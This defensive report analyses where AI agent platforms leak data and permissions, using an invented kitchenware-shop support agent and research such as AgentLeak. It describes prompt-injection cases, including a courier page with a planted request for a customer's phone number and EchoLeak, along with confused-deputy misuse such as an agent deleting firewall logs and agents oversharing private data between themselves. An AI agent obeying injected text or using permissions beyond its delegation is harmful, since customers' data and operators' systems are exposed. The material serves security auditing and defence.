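# Unaudited boundaries in AI agent platforms: where data and permissions leak, and how to find the leaks

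## What an agent platform is and where its boundaries lie

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets the model's output trigger actions in other software. An agent platform is software that runs agents and connects them to users, credentials, tools, memory, networks and the companies that supply the models. Businesses use these platforms to answer customers, process documents, write code and update records.

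Each of those connections joins parties with different rights. A *boundary* is a point where data or authority passes between such parties, and a platform's *perimeter* is the set of all its boundaries. At a boundary, information can reach someone who has no right to it, or someone can gain a power nobody meant to give them.

### How an agent run works

A plain chatbot takes in text and returns text, while an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, breaks the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, the agent acts with whatever tools it has, and the outcome becomes input for the next plan. The report separates the model from the *harness*, the software that turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. This matters for security because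 a language model holds no passwords and opens no network connections. It can act only through the harness, which can block the actions it requests.

*MemLineage* (2026), a paper on protecting agent memory, adds a memory store and a set of long-lived keys to this description. The host program picks entries from the store to insert into the next prompt, and it holds the keys on behalf of one or more *principals*. A principal is a person, organisation or program with its own rights.

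A single request can take many turns of the loop. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a study of the personal data that agents pass to tools, puts the number of tool calls per request at 5 to 20. A short question can therefore lead to a dozen exchanges with systems the user never sees.

### One request through a support deployment

Suppose an online kitchenware shop runs a support agent. Customers reach it through a chat channel on the shop's website. The agent can look up customers in the shop's database and issue refunds through a tool that a payment company operates. A helper agent handles delivery questions and can open the courier's tracking pages. The platform stores notes from earlier conversations as memory. The shop has no model of its own, so it reaches one through a *router*, a service that forwards model requests to one of several providers.

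The shop is invented, but the pattern is common. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that customer-facing agents in mid-2026 mostly had narrow jobs like this, with a distinct hand-off when another agent had to take over.

A customer, Mara, writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. Her message crosses the *entry* boundary, which concerns who can call the agent, and as whom. The platform has to tie the message to an account, and a signed-in session is better proof than an order number, which anyone could have copied from a parcel. *ToolMinimize* treats this crossing as trusted because the user chooses to interact. That is reasonable in a study of the user's own privacy, but the shop has to worry that the person typing is not Mara.

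The platform then builds a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, Mara's message and any stored notes about her, and sends it across the *provider* boundary to the router. The prompt crosses this boundary again on every turn of the loop, usually longer each time because the results of earlier steps are added to it. The router company and the model provider are separate firms, and either could keep what passes through. Some providers promise *zero data retention*, meaning they will not store the prompts they receive, but the shop cannot check that promise from the replies.

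The model's first output is a request to look up Mara's order, and the platform needs a credential to carry it out. The agent logs in to the database with a *service account*, a software identity with its own credentials and permissions. Mara has the right to see only one customer's orders, but the service account can read everyone's because the agent has to be able to serve any customer. The *identity* boundary concerns what this credential permits and for whom the agent is using it at that moment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a similar excess in a calendar bot that can read all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. It recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys.

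Standards for agent identity and authorization are still unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent should receive authority to act for a user, and how to determine the least privilege it needs when its actions are hard to predict. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

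The look-up goes through a *tool server*, a program that provides functions for an agent to call. The *tool* boundary lies between the agent and the systems it uses. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 of 30 prominent agents as supporting MCP at the end of 2025. Its use has grown since. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

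The refund tool shows the two ways a boundary can fail. The payment company needs only an order number and an amount. If the agent also sends Mara's address and her whole complaint, that is a *data leak*, meaning that information reaches a party that has no right to it or does not need it for the task. It is a leak even if the payment company is honest and the refund goes through, because, as *ToolMinimize* points out, a tool's operator is a separate entity with its own data policies.

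If Mara can instead get the agent to refund a stranger's order to her card, that is a *permission leak*, meaning that a party gains the use of rights nobody meant it to have. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a staff member outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

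The support agent asks the helper agent whether the courier recorded any damage. This crosses the *internal* boundary, which covers other agents, memory and logs. The crossing is easy to overlook because nothing has left the shop's systems. Yet a note about Mara could turn up in the next customer's conversation, and staff who read the logs could see records that they would not be allowed to see in the database. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a failure in a deployment much like this one. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to its support agent without a proper review. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

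Suppose the helper opens the courier's tracking page, and the page contains a sentence, addressed to AI systems, that asks for the customer's phone number. A human clerk would ignore it, but the model receives the page as text in the same prompt as the shop's own instructions and may act on it. This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, attributes the problem to a blurring of data and instructions. It adds that the same attack may only produce misleading text from a chatbot, but can lead to a real action when the target is an agent with tools.

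Whether the phone number gets out depends on the *exit* boundary, which covers every way data can leave the platform. The chat reply is the obvious route, but data can also leave in any email the agent can send or in the helper's web requests, since a web address can contain data.

Mara gets her refund, and the platform saves a *trace*, the full record of one agent run with its messages, tool calls and results. A trace is the best evidence of what happened, but it also contains a copy of all the sensitive data the run handled, so it is on the internal boundary too.

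Researchers do not agree on how many boundaries an agent has. *ToolMinimize* identifies three, between user and agent, agent and tool, and agent and agent. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, divides the agent's surroundings into an untrusted input side, a protected core and an output side, and finds the crossings between them unguarded in most current frameworks. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, identifies seven boundaries. This report uses six, defined by the parties involved, because the remedy depends on who is on the other side. Similarly, Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation fully controls its internal links between agents, can govern a link to another firm by contract, and may have no governance behind a link to the open web. The shop, for example, can rewrite its helper agent and hold the router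 company to an agreement, but it has no control over what the courier's page contains.

### What it means to audit a boundary

Auditing a boundary means knowing that it exists, knowing its rule, testing that the rule holds, and keeping a record of who did what. A boundary has an *audit gap* if any of these is missing.

Operators need more than a diagram from launch day to know which boundaries exist. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some agents create sub-agents and that tools may act outside the area the platform monitors. It advises operators to keep a registry of agents and periodically compare it with the agents actually running.

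As for the rule, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of the software layer that runs agents, attaches one yes/no question to each boundary, for instance whether an action stays inside its permitted folder and size limit. The form is worth copying, because a rule put that way can fail a test. For the shop, the questions might look like this:

| Boundary | Question for the support deployment | Record that would answer it |
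|---|---|---|
| Entry | Does every message come from the account it is filed under? | Sign-in log joined to the chat |
| Identity | Does each database query return only the current customer's rows? | Query log with the customer's identity |
| Tool | Does the payment company receive only the order number and amount? | Full arguments of each refund call |
| Internal | Do notes about one customer stay out of other customers' runs? | List of memory entries used in each run |
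| Exit | Do web requests go only to the courier's site, without personal data? | Outgoing network log |
| Provider | Do prompts go only to providers that the shop has approved? | Router log naming the provider for each call |

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, contains a good rule that a tool server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The *host*, the application in which the agent runs, must enforce it. A shop could therefore adopt the standard but connect a badly written host that sends every conversation to every server, so the rule still needs to be tested. One successful test is not enough, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, and some systems check a permission once at start-up and then reuse the answer.

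The record of an agent's actions is often the weakest part. When someone misuses a trusted agent, the logs show that agent doing things it has permission to do. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that such entries look legitimate, which delays detection. The sample tool call in the Model Context Protocol project's July release post includes the tool's name, the arguments and the client software's name, but no user. The user's authority has to come separately, normally through OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens. Unless the shop links the tool call to that authority, it may know that its agent paid a refund but not who requested it. Booth and colleagues include how to tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation among their open questions. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 10 gave detailed action traces, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only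 a notice when the user hit a rate limit.

### Why model tests and certificates are no substitute

Auditing a boundary is different from testing a model's behaviour. A model test might show that the model follows an instruction hidden in a web page once in a thousand pages, but the shop still needs to know what the refund tool does on that one occasion. A refund limit in the tool's code holds whatever text the model produces, but a limit written into the prompt holds only when the model follows it. Some leaks involve no misbehaviour by the model at all, as when a memory store returns the wrong customer's notes. Reid and colleagues' term *assurance* is close to the idea of a boundary audit. It means checking that the controls work, as distinct from checking that the agents are reliable.

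Certification covers a company's controls and procedures. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, for example, gives an independent auditor's opinion on a firm's security controls over a period of time. Certifications are much easier to find than test results. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, 5 had no documented compliance standard, 23 had no information on third-party testing, and 25 had no published internal safety results. A buyer who relied on what vendors publish would therefore have learned more about their certifications than about their boundaries. The counts include only public documents up to the end of 2025, so they would miss private tests.

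LiteLLM, whose software many companies use as a model router, shows that a company advertising security certifications can still ship malicious code. On March 24, 2026, an attacker's code went out in two versions of its package, which stayed available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). The company's website was advertising SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, TechInformed reported. The case is imperfect evidence against certificates in general, because Delve, the compliance firm that reportedly handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, was responding at the time to an anonymous post about its work, and denied issuing fake reports. LiteLLM has since completed a recertification with an independent auditor, according to its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. But even though the company had hardened its systems after March, its own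 release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version on October 21, as Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) acknowledge in *What we are changing after October 21*. A shop that sends every prompt through such a router can treat a certificate as a reason to ask further questions about the provider boundary, but not as evidence of what the software installed this morning does with Mara's address.

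### What each kind of evidence can observe

Direct audits are rare in the research literature. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 3 are audits, while 11 present attacks, 12 present defences and 10 present benchmarks. Most knowledge of these boundaries comes from other kinds of work, each of which covers them only partly.

Theory can prove that a leak is possible even when every component obeys its own rule, but not how often such leaks happen. In a controlled experiment, researchers build the platform themselves, so they can read every internal message and count leaks exactly, but their system may differ from any commercial one. Tests of commercial platforms examine the real product, but mostly from outside, where testers can't see the internal traffic, and the vendor can change the software the next day. Large-scale scans can find missing checks across thousands of programs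 or servers, but seldom show whether anyone has exploited them. A planted secret, or *canary token*, is a unique fake credential left in one place, so any use of it shows that someone read that place. An unused token proves little, since a thief may have kept it without using it. Incident reports cover only the actual harm that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

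## Why separately checked boundaries still leak, and six kinds of audit gap

A platform can pass a separate check at every boundary and still leak data. Data usually enters at one boundary and leaves at another, so a reviewer who checks each boundary alone never traces its full path. Computer scientists worked out most of the reasons for such leaks between 1973 and 1988, when many people shared one machine, and their arguments apply to agents with few changes.

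### Checking every request

*Complete mediation* is the principle that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, treat it as the main foundation of any protection system. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also gives designers reason to distrust saved results of earlier checks, because the requester's authority may have changed.

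At the kitchenware shop, complete mediation means a fresh check on each database query, refund and web request. The hard part is identifying the source of each request, because the database receives the same valid log-in from the service account whether the query was prompted by Mara, a stranger posing as Mara, or a sentence planted on the courier's page. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, since a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent may take.

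*Least privilege*, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, gives each program and user only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a permission. The principle is hard to apply to agents because, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, a language model has no fixed program, so a developer cannot tell in advance which permissions it will need. The shop's agent needs every customer's record over a day but only one in each conversation, so as a partial solution the platform could issue a credential for Mara's rows when her session starts and cancel it when she leaves.

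Some attacks succeed even when the system checks every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) matches known attacks on agents to the principles they violate. It attributes one attack, involving exposed network ports on the coding agent Devin, to excess privilege and uncontrolled information flow. It does not list a violation of complete mediation, the principle that every request must be checked, for that attack.

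### Acting with someone else's authority

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

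No check failed in this story. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, but could not specify to the operating system which one it was using for each file. The shop's agent has the same problem when it uses the service account's rights to carry out a customer's request.

In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong on the day someone granted the licence. Spotting the fault would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. On an agent platform, too, a new permission can invalidate an earlier review. If the shop approves web browsing in January and adds refunds in March, the January approval dates from when the agent could not yet move money.

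Tymshare first added a way for a program to switch between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. The user would have given the compiler a token for the output file, and that token could not have opened the billing file. The shop could similarly give the agent a token for Mara's order instead of the right to refund any order number. If a customer then persuaded the model to refund a stranger, the token would not permit it. This changes the design, since Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and access control systems are fundamentally different. But a token does not stop an agent from copying data it is allowed to read into a place where it is allowed to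 write.

### Following data after a permitted read

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is about that copying. *Confinement* means running a program on private data so that it cannot pass the data to anyone except its caller. Lampson observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

Lampson listed the routes a leak could take. A program might store the data until its owner next called it, write it to a file, or send it in a message. It might also encode the data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see anyway, or in its effect on the machine's speed. To block these routes, a confined program must keep nothing between calls, and any program it calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts that program.

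Most agent platforms break these rules by design. Memory between conversations is a selling point, and the shop's helper agent is useful because it opens pages on somebody else's server. The refund call resembles Lampson's bill, a legitimate message that can carry extra information. Lampson's remedy was to restrict the bill's format so that it could carry only a few bits. Similarly, a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an amount leaks far less than one with a free-text field for the reason.

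Saltzer and Schroeder described a more ambitious control, called putting strings on information. For example, a taxpayer who shows income records to an adviser wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a mailing-list firm. One system of the period, ADEPT, labelled each output file with the highest classification of anything that had gone into it. The same method would suit an agent, whose model mixes material from many places in a single prompt, but after a few turns nearly everything would carry the strictest label and the agent could hardly send anything.

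Labels that list permitted readers also leave out purpose. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed judging a flow of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists what a full norm must specify, which is the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes. The shop can appropriately give the courier Mara's address to deliver a kettle, but giving the courier the same address for an advertising list breaks the norm. Only the condition has changed, and an ordinary access list cannot express that change.

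Contextual integrity also covers information that appears in no database. An agent might infer from three orders that Mara has a new baby, and Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern such inferences. The theory's weak point is that people disagree about norms. Nissenbaum concedes that the purposes behind a setting's norms are often contentious. An auditor who uses the theory therefore needs the operator to write down which flows it considers appropriate, and should expect arguments about the list.

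### Counting flows instead of components

A review that checks each component separately can miss many of the possible data flows between them. Suppose the shop's agent draws on eight data sources: the customer's message, the orders table, the address table, the payment history, stored notes, the helper's findings, the returns manual and old traces. It has five exits: the chat reply, outgoing email, the refund call, the helper's web requests and the prompt sent to the router. A reviewer who inspects each component once makes 8 + 5 = 13 checks. But data from any source can leave through any exit, so there are 8 × 5 = 40 possible flows. The agent is allowed to read the address table and the payment company is an approved destination, so both components pass, even though nobody has checked whether addresses may go to the payment company.

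Tools add more routes. If data can pass through up to three tools on its way out, in any order and each at most once, there are 16 possible sequences, including the one with no tools, and therefore 16 × 40 = 640 routes.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes the same point about permissions, which can each look harmless but together create a risk that reviewing them one at a time misses. One of its examples is an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier described a simpler case, in which knowing whether a user called O'Hara can reach a file also requires knowing whether O'Hara can change the file's access list, or change who may change it. For agents, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) places the threat in how actions combine, rather than in any single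 action.

An audit needs fewer decisions than there are flows or routes, though, because the same decision often applies to many of them. If the eight sources fall into three classes of sensitivity and the five exits into two classes of recipient, six decisions cover all forty flows. If a reliable label stays with the data from source to exit, the route doesn't matter, so the 640 routes reduce to 40 pairs of source and exit. The route matters again if the label is lost when the model writes a summary.

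### The audience rule

A data flow is acceptable only if everyone who will receive the data may read it. In set notation, this audience rule is *M* ⊆ *R(d)*, where *M* is the audience for an item *d* and *R(d)* is the set of parties who may read *d*.

Suppose the shop adds its agent to a staff chat channel with three members: the manager, a support clerk and a warehouse contractor.

| Item | Manager may read | Clerk may read | Contractor may read | May go to the channel |
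|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer addresses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier prices | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wages | Yes | No | No | No |

A platform that checks only the requester's rights can leak data no matter who asks. The agent might post wages when the manager asks, show addresses to the contractor when the clerk asks, or show supplier prices to the clerk when the contractor asks. Using the most junior member's rights would not help, because the clerk and the contractor can each see something the other can't. The agent can safely post only what all three are allowed to see, which here is the returns policy.

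*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent discloses salaries while answering questions in a channel. OAuth lets software act for one person with a subset of that person's permissions, but the white paper found no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that all members of a channel share. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, proposes that the platform work out these shared permissions before it fetches anything, so that salaries never reach the agent. A filter on the output acts only after the model has read the data, and it may not recognise a salary inside a paraphrase. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells authorization products, but the reasoning does not depend on the product.

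Memory also needs a version of the rule, because a remembered remark has no access list. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) labels each remembered fact with the set of people present when the agent recorded it. If the agent's owner, Bob and Alice discuss something as a group, the agent may recall it later in a private conversation between the owner and Bob, but it may not bring a fact from that private conversation back to the group. When the platform cannot tell who is in the conversation, the agent may use only public items. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a similar design, keeps the label on the fact through every transformation. It rejects the simpler option of a separate memory for each user because Bob would lose access to things he had heard himself.

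The rule also applies outside chat. The audience for a refund call is the payment company, and the audience for a prompt is the router company and the model provider. In a channel that keeps its history, the audience also includes anyone who joins later, whom a check of current members will miss. The rule is only a minimum. It prevents disclosure to people without reading rights, but it doesn't detect data flowing for the wrong purpose or prevent a permission leak such as Hardy's.

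### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few teams will check forty flows by hand, so practitioners use shortcuts. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can put text in front of such an agent can include instructions to fetch the data and send it out, which is a prompt injection attack. Willison adds that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, which can give an agent all three even if no single tool does.

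Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do at most two of these things in a session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that reads the open web and knows the user's private details. To comply, it asks the user to confirm each booking and opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources.

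In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of changing state, which covers harms other than data theft. But on Hacker News, Willison (simonw, 2025) objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without private data. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Both shortcuts also address only attacks. The financial officer's agent can disclose salaries without any malicious text, so a team that relies on the trifecta alone would miss that leak.

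The main objection is that useful agents need all three properties. The shop's agent, for example, reads messages from strangers, looks up customers and pays refunds. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, describes this as the trade-off for usefulness and recalls pilot projects that failed because their agents could do too little. Meta admits that the rule is a poor fit for some uses people want, such as background tasks that run with nobody available to approve actions.

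McKerchar responds by assuming that an attacker will take control of the model and using controls outside the model to limit what it can then do. In one such design, the agent chooses a tool and its parameters, while a separate process holds the credential and makes the call in a fixed format. The shop's refund tool could send money only to the card used for the order. The helper could open the tracking page in a run without customer data and return only "damaged" or "not damaged". The agent would still nominally have all three properties, but an attacker who planted a sentence would find little data to steal and have nowhere to send it.

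Human approval, Meta's fallback, looks weaker. Willison reported in August 2026 on a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89%. Anthropic sells that reviewer, so the comparison should be treated with caution, but the human refusal rate alone is a problem for any platform that relies on people to reject dangerous commands.

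Better models are another possible reply. In the same August post, Willison described tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in the coding agent Claude Code. This is strong evidence of progress, but even if the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the reviewer could stop a malicious software package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run. Earlier defences had also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. In an October 2025 paper, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through.

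For most deployments, the easiest of the three properties to restrict is the agent's ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison described in June 2026, limits outbound network requests with fixed rules that are enforced without a model. It does not stop injected text from reaching the model. OpenAI's security chief said that the mode removes some functionality and is not meant for everyone. The objection therefore shows that the Rule of Two fails as a ban, but the rule is still useful as a warning that an agent with all three properties needs a control that works even when the model follows injected instructions.

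### Six kinds of audit gap

The classification below is this report's own. It sorts gaps by the check that nobody made.

| Kind of gap | Definition | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary missing from the inventory | Data or authority crosses at a point that is on nobody's list | A developer gives the helper agent web search and tells no one |
| One-sided check | The platform checks who may read the data but not who will receive it | The agent reads an address with permission and includes it in a refund call |
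| Unreviewed default permission | Access exists because the software came with it or someone once enabled it, and nobody has decided that the agent needs it | The service account can delete orders |
| Unverified identity | The platform acts on a claim about who is asking, without adequate proof | An order number is enough to open Mara's account |
| Unverified promise | The operator relies on another party's statement about how it handles data or authority, without testing it | The router company promises zero data retention |
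| Unusable record | The record is absent, or it cannot show who caused an action and what data moved | The log shows a refund but no customer who asked for it |

Each of the six kinds of audit gap is a failure in one of the four parts of a boundary audit. If the inventory is incomplete, nobody knows the missing boundary exists. If a default is unreviewed, nobody chose the boundary's rule. One-sided checks, unverified identities and unverified promises all mean that nobody tested the rule where it matters. An unusable record leaves no evidence of what happened.

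No operator can prove that an inventory is complete, so an audit can find and close leaks but cannot certify that none remain. Lampson saw no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a more general reason. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would mean showing that someone had anticipated every threat.

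Default permissions tend to survive because nobody complains about them. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a mistake in a rule that grants access usually locks someone out, and that person soon reports it, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access usually lets someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They recommended denying access by default. McKerchar found, however, that most programs that run agents offer some kind of sandbox, a restricted area for the agent to work in, but leave it off by default.

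One-sided checks and unverified identities need different remedies. Kolhe groups four flaws from 2025 as cases where systems checked reads but not output. That fits EchoLeak, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot could read files with the victim's permissions and send data to an attacker's address. It does not fit the ServiceNow flaw, in which the platform accepted an attacker as someone else, so a check on the output's audience would have approved the attacker.

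As Lampson explained, a promise not to leak is hard to verify because the customer usually sees no sign when it is broken. When he called a program trusted, he meant only that the customer believed it would not leak.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed *compromise recording*, the idea that a reliable sign of a break-in can sometimes replace prevention. For example, a strong padlock on a flimsy cabinet forces a thief to damage the cabinet. They thought the idea applied "only imperfectly" to computers, where an intruder can erase the traces. When an agent is misused, there may be no traces to erase, because its log entries look legitimate.

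One leak can involve several gaps. If a stranger uses Mara's order number to get a refund, the shop has an unverified identity. If the log doesn't show who requested the refund, the shop also has an unusable record. An auditor should write down both, since fixing the sign-in would not reveal how many earlier refunds were fraudulent.

Theory cannot show how often each gap occurs. Hardy described one lost billing file, and Lampson listed the leaks that came to mind. Forty possible flows might include thirty leaks or none. Even a table of real attacks, like the one in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, covers only attacks that researchers looked for and published, so its counts reflect their interests as well as the state of agent platforms. To estimate rates, researchers have to run agents and count the leaks.

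## Experiments on messages and memory shared between agents

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, counted leaks inside systems they built themselves, where they could read every message between agents. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. They ran every scenario on each of five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B), once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker. Discarding 21 incomplete runs left 4,979 traces, each covering both versions of a scenario. All five models date from 2024, so the leak rates are out of date, but later researchers have reused the method.

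### How AgentLeak defines and detects a leak

Each scenario has a *vault* of sensitive fields and an *allowed set*, the few fields that the task needs. The median vault holds 29 fields and the median allowed set holds 3. Two experts rated every field, and it entered the allowed set only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. If *V* is the vault and *A* the allowed set, a leak occurs when some field *v* is in *V* but not in *A*, and for some channel *C*

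sim(*v*, content(*C*)) > τ

Here sim measures how closely the channel's content matches the field, and the threshold τ is 0.72. The definition is based on contextual integrity but reduces a norm to a list of fields, and the formula has no term for who reads the channel.

In one sample task, an agent has to book a follow-up appointment for a patient, John Smith, and check his insurance with the billing department. The scheduling agent needs his name and preferences, but not his diagnosis. Suppose the coordinator tells the scheduling agent that Smith is being treated for diabetes. The detector's first stage searches for unique markers planted in the vault and finds none. The second stage searches for fixed formats, such as Social Security numbers and diagnostic codes, and finds none because the coordinator paraphrased the code. In the third stage, a small language model compares the message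 with the vault and flags the diagnosis, so the trace counts as a leak. Smith receives an ordinary confirmation, and a reviewer who read only that would pass the run.

The third stage matters because searching for planted markers alone found only 8% of the leaks in a labelled test set, while the full detector found 93%. About 95% of the passages the full detector flagged were real leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the detector misses some paraphrases. But false alarms raise the rates, since one wrongly flagged passage is enough to count a whole trace as leaking. The paper is also unclear about what counts as a leak. Its formula exempts the allowed fields, but a table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised for internal sharing, which would make even a necessary message a leak.

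### What leaked through the seven channels

AgentLeak can record seven channels, but El Yagoubi and colleagues measured only three of them at full scale.

| Channel | Extent of the test | Share with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 4,979 traces | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 4,979 traces | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 4,979 traces | 46.7% |
| Data sent to tools | 100 scenarios per model | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
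| Logs | 100 scenarios per model | Higher than for tools; 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Data returned by tools | One demonstration workflow | No rate |
| Files the agents create | One demonstration workflow | No rate |

None of the seven is the prompt that goes to the model provider, although it can contain everything the others do.

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a single agent leaked data in 43.2% of its final answers, while two agents dividing the work leaked data in 27.2%. They acknowledge that the coordinator's more structured instructions may explain part of the difference. But the pair could also leak data through messages and memory, and 68.9% of traces leaked in at least one of the three main channels.

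Attacks made little difference to these rates. In the half of the scenarios that contained no attack, agents leaked through messages 69.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of privacy in agent dialogue, criticises AgentLeak for an adversarial framing, and these figures partly answer that criticism. A smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks found message leaks in only 28% to 35% of runs. AgentLeak attributes its higher overall rate to attacks, but the 69.3% rate in its own attack-free scenarios rules that out. The gap remains unexplained and suggests that the absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up.

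### How much an output-only audit misses

An auditor who read only the final answers would have missed about 61% of the traces that leaked. Of the 4,979 traces, about 3,430 (68.9%) leaked somewhere, but only 27.2% leaked in the answer. In 2,076 traces, a message or the memory leaked while the answer was clean. The paper's headline claim is that audits of the final output miss 41.7% of violations, but its tables show that 41.7% is the share of all traces, including those with no leak.

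The last column below makes the same correction for each model.

| Model | Answer leaked | Messages leaked | Only internal channels leaked | Share of leaking traces missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |

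Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both channels, but an audit of outputs alone would have missed a larger share of its leaks than of any other model's. The absence of leaks in an agent's answers is therefore poor evidence that its messages are also free of them. Reading the messages would have caught almost every leaking trace, since only about 0.1% of traces leaked elsewhere but not in the messages.

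### Whether sharing inside one system does any harm

When two of an operator's own agents share a record that no outsider sees, the sharing may not harm anyone. El Yagoubi and colleagues concede much of this. They say that AgentLeak mainly measures whether agents share more than a task needs, which they distinguish from an increased risk of a breach and from an actual breach. They accept that the extra sharing may be tolerable if an operator fully trusts its agents and secures its logs.

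Their reply is partly legal and partly practical. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and Quebec's Law 25 require data minimisation, which means using only the personal data an organisation needs, even internally. On a strict reading, oversharing between agents could break these laws without any breach, though the paper leaves that question to regulators. In practice, platforms log and store the messages, infrastructure companies may be able to read them, and an attacker who takes over one agent gets whatever the other agents have sent it. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on leaks in software-writing agents, adds that an access key that enters the shared context can reappear in generated code or in the final reply.

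The practical argument is stronger, because an attacker who plants a sentence on the courier's page can extract only what the kitchenware shop's helper agent has been given. But the operator's question does limit what the results mean. The 68.8% is a rate of unnecessary sharing, and judging how much of that sharing is harmful requires knowing who reads the messages.

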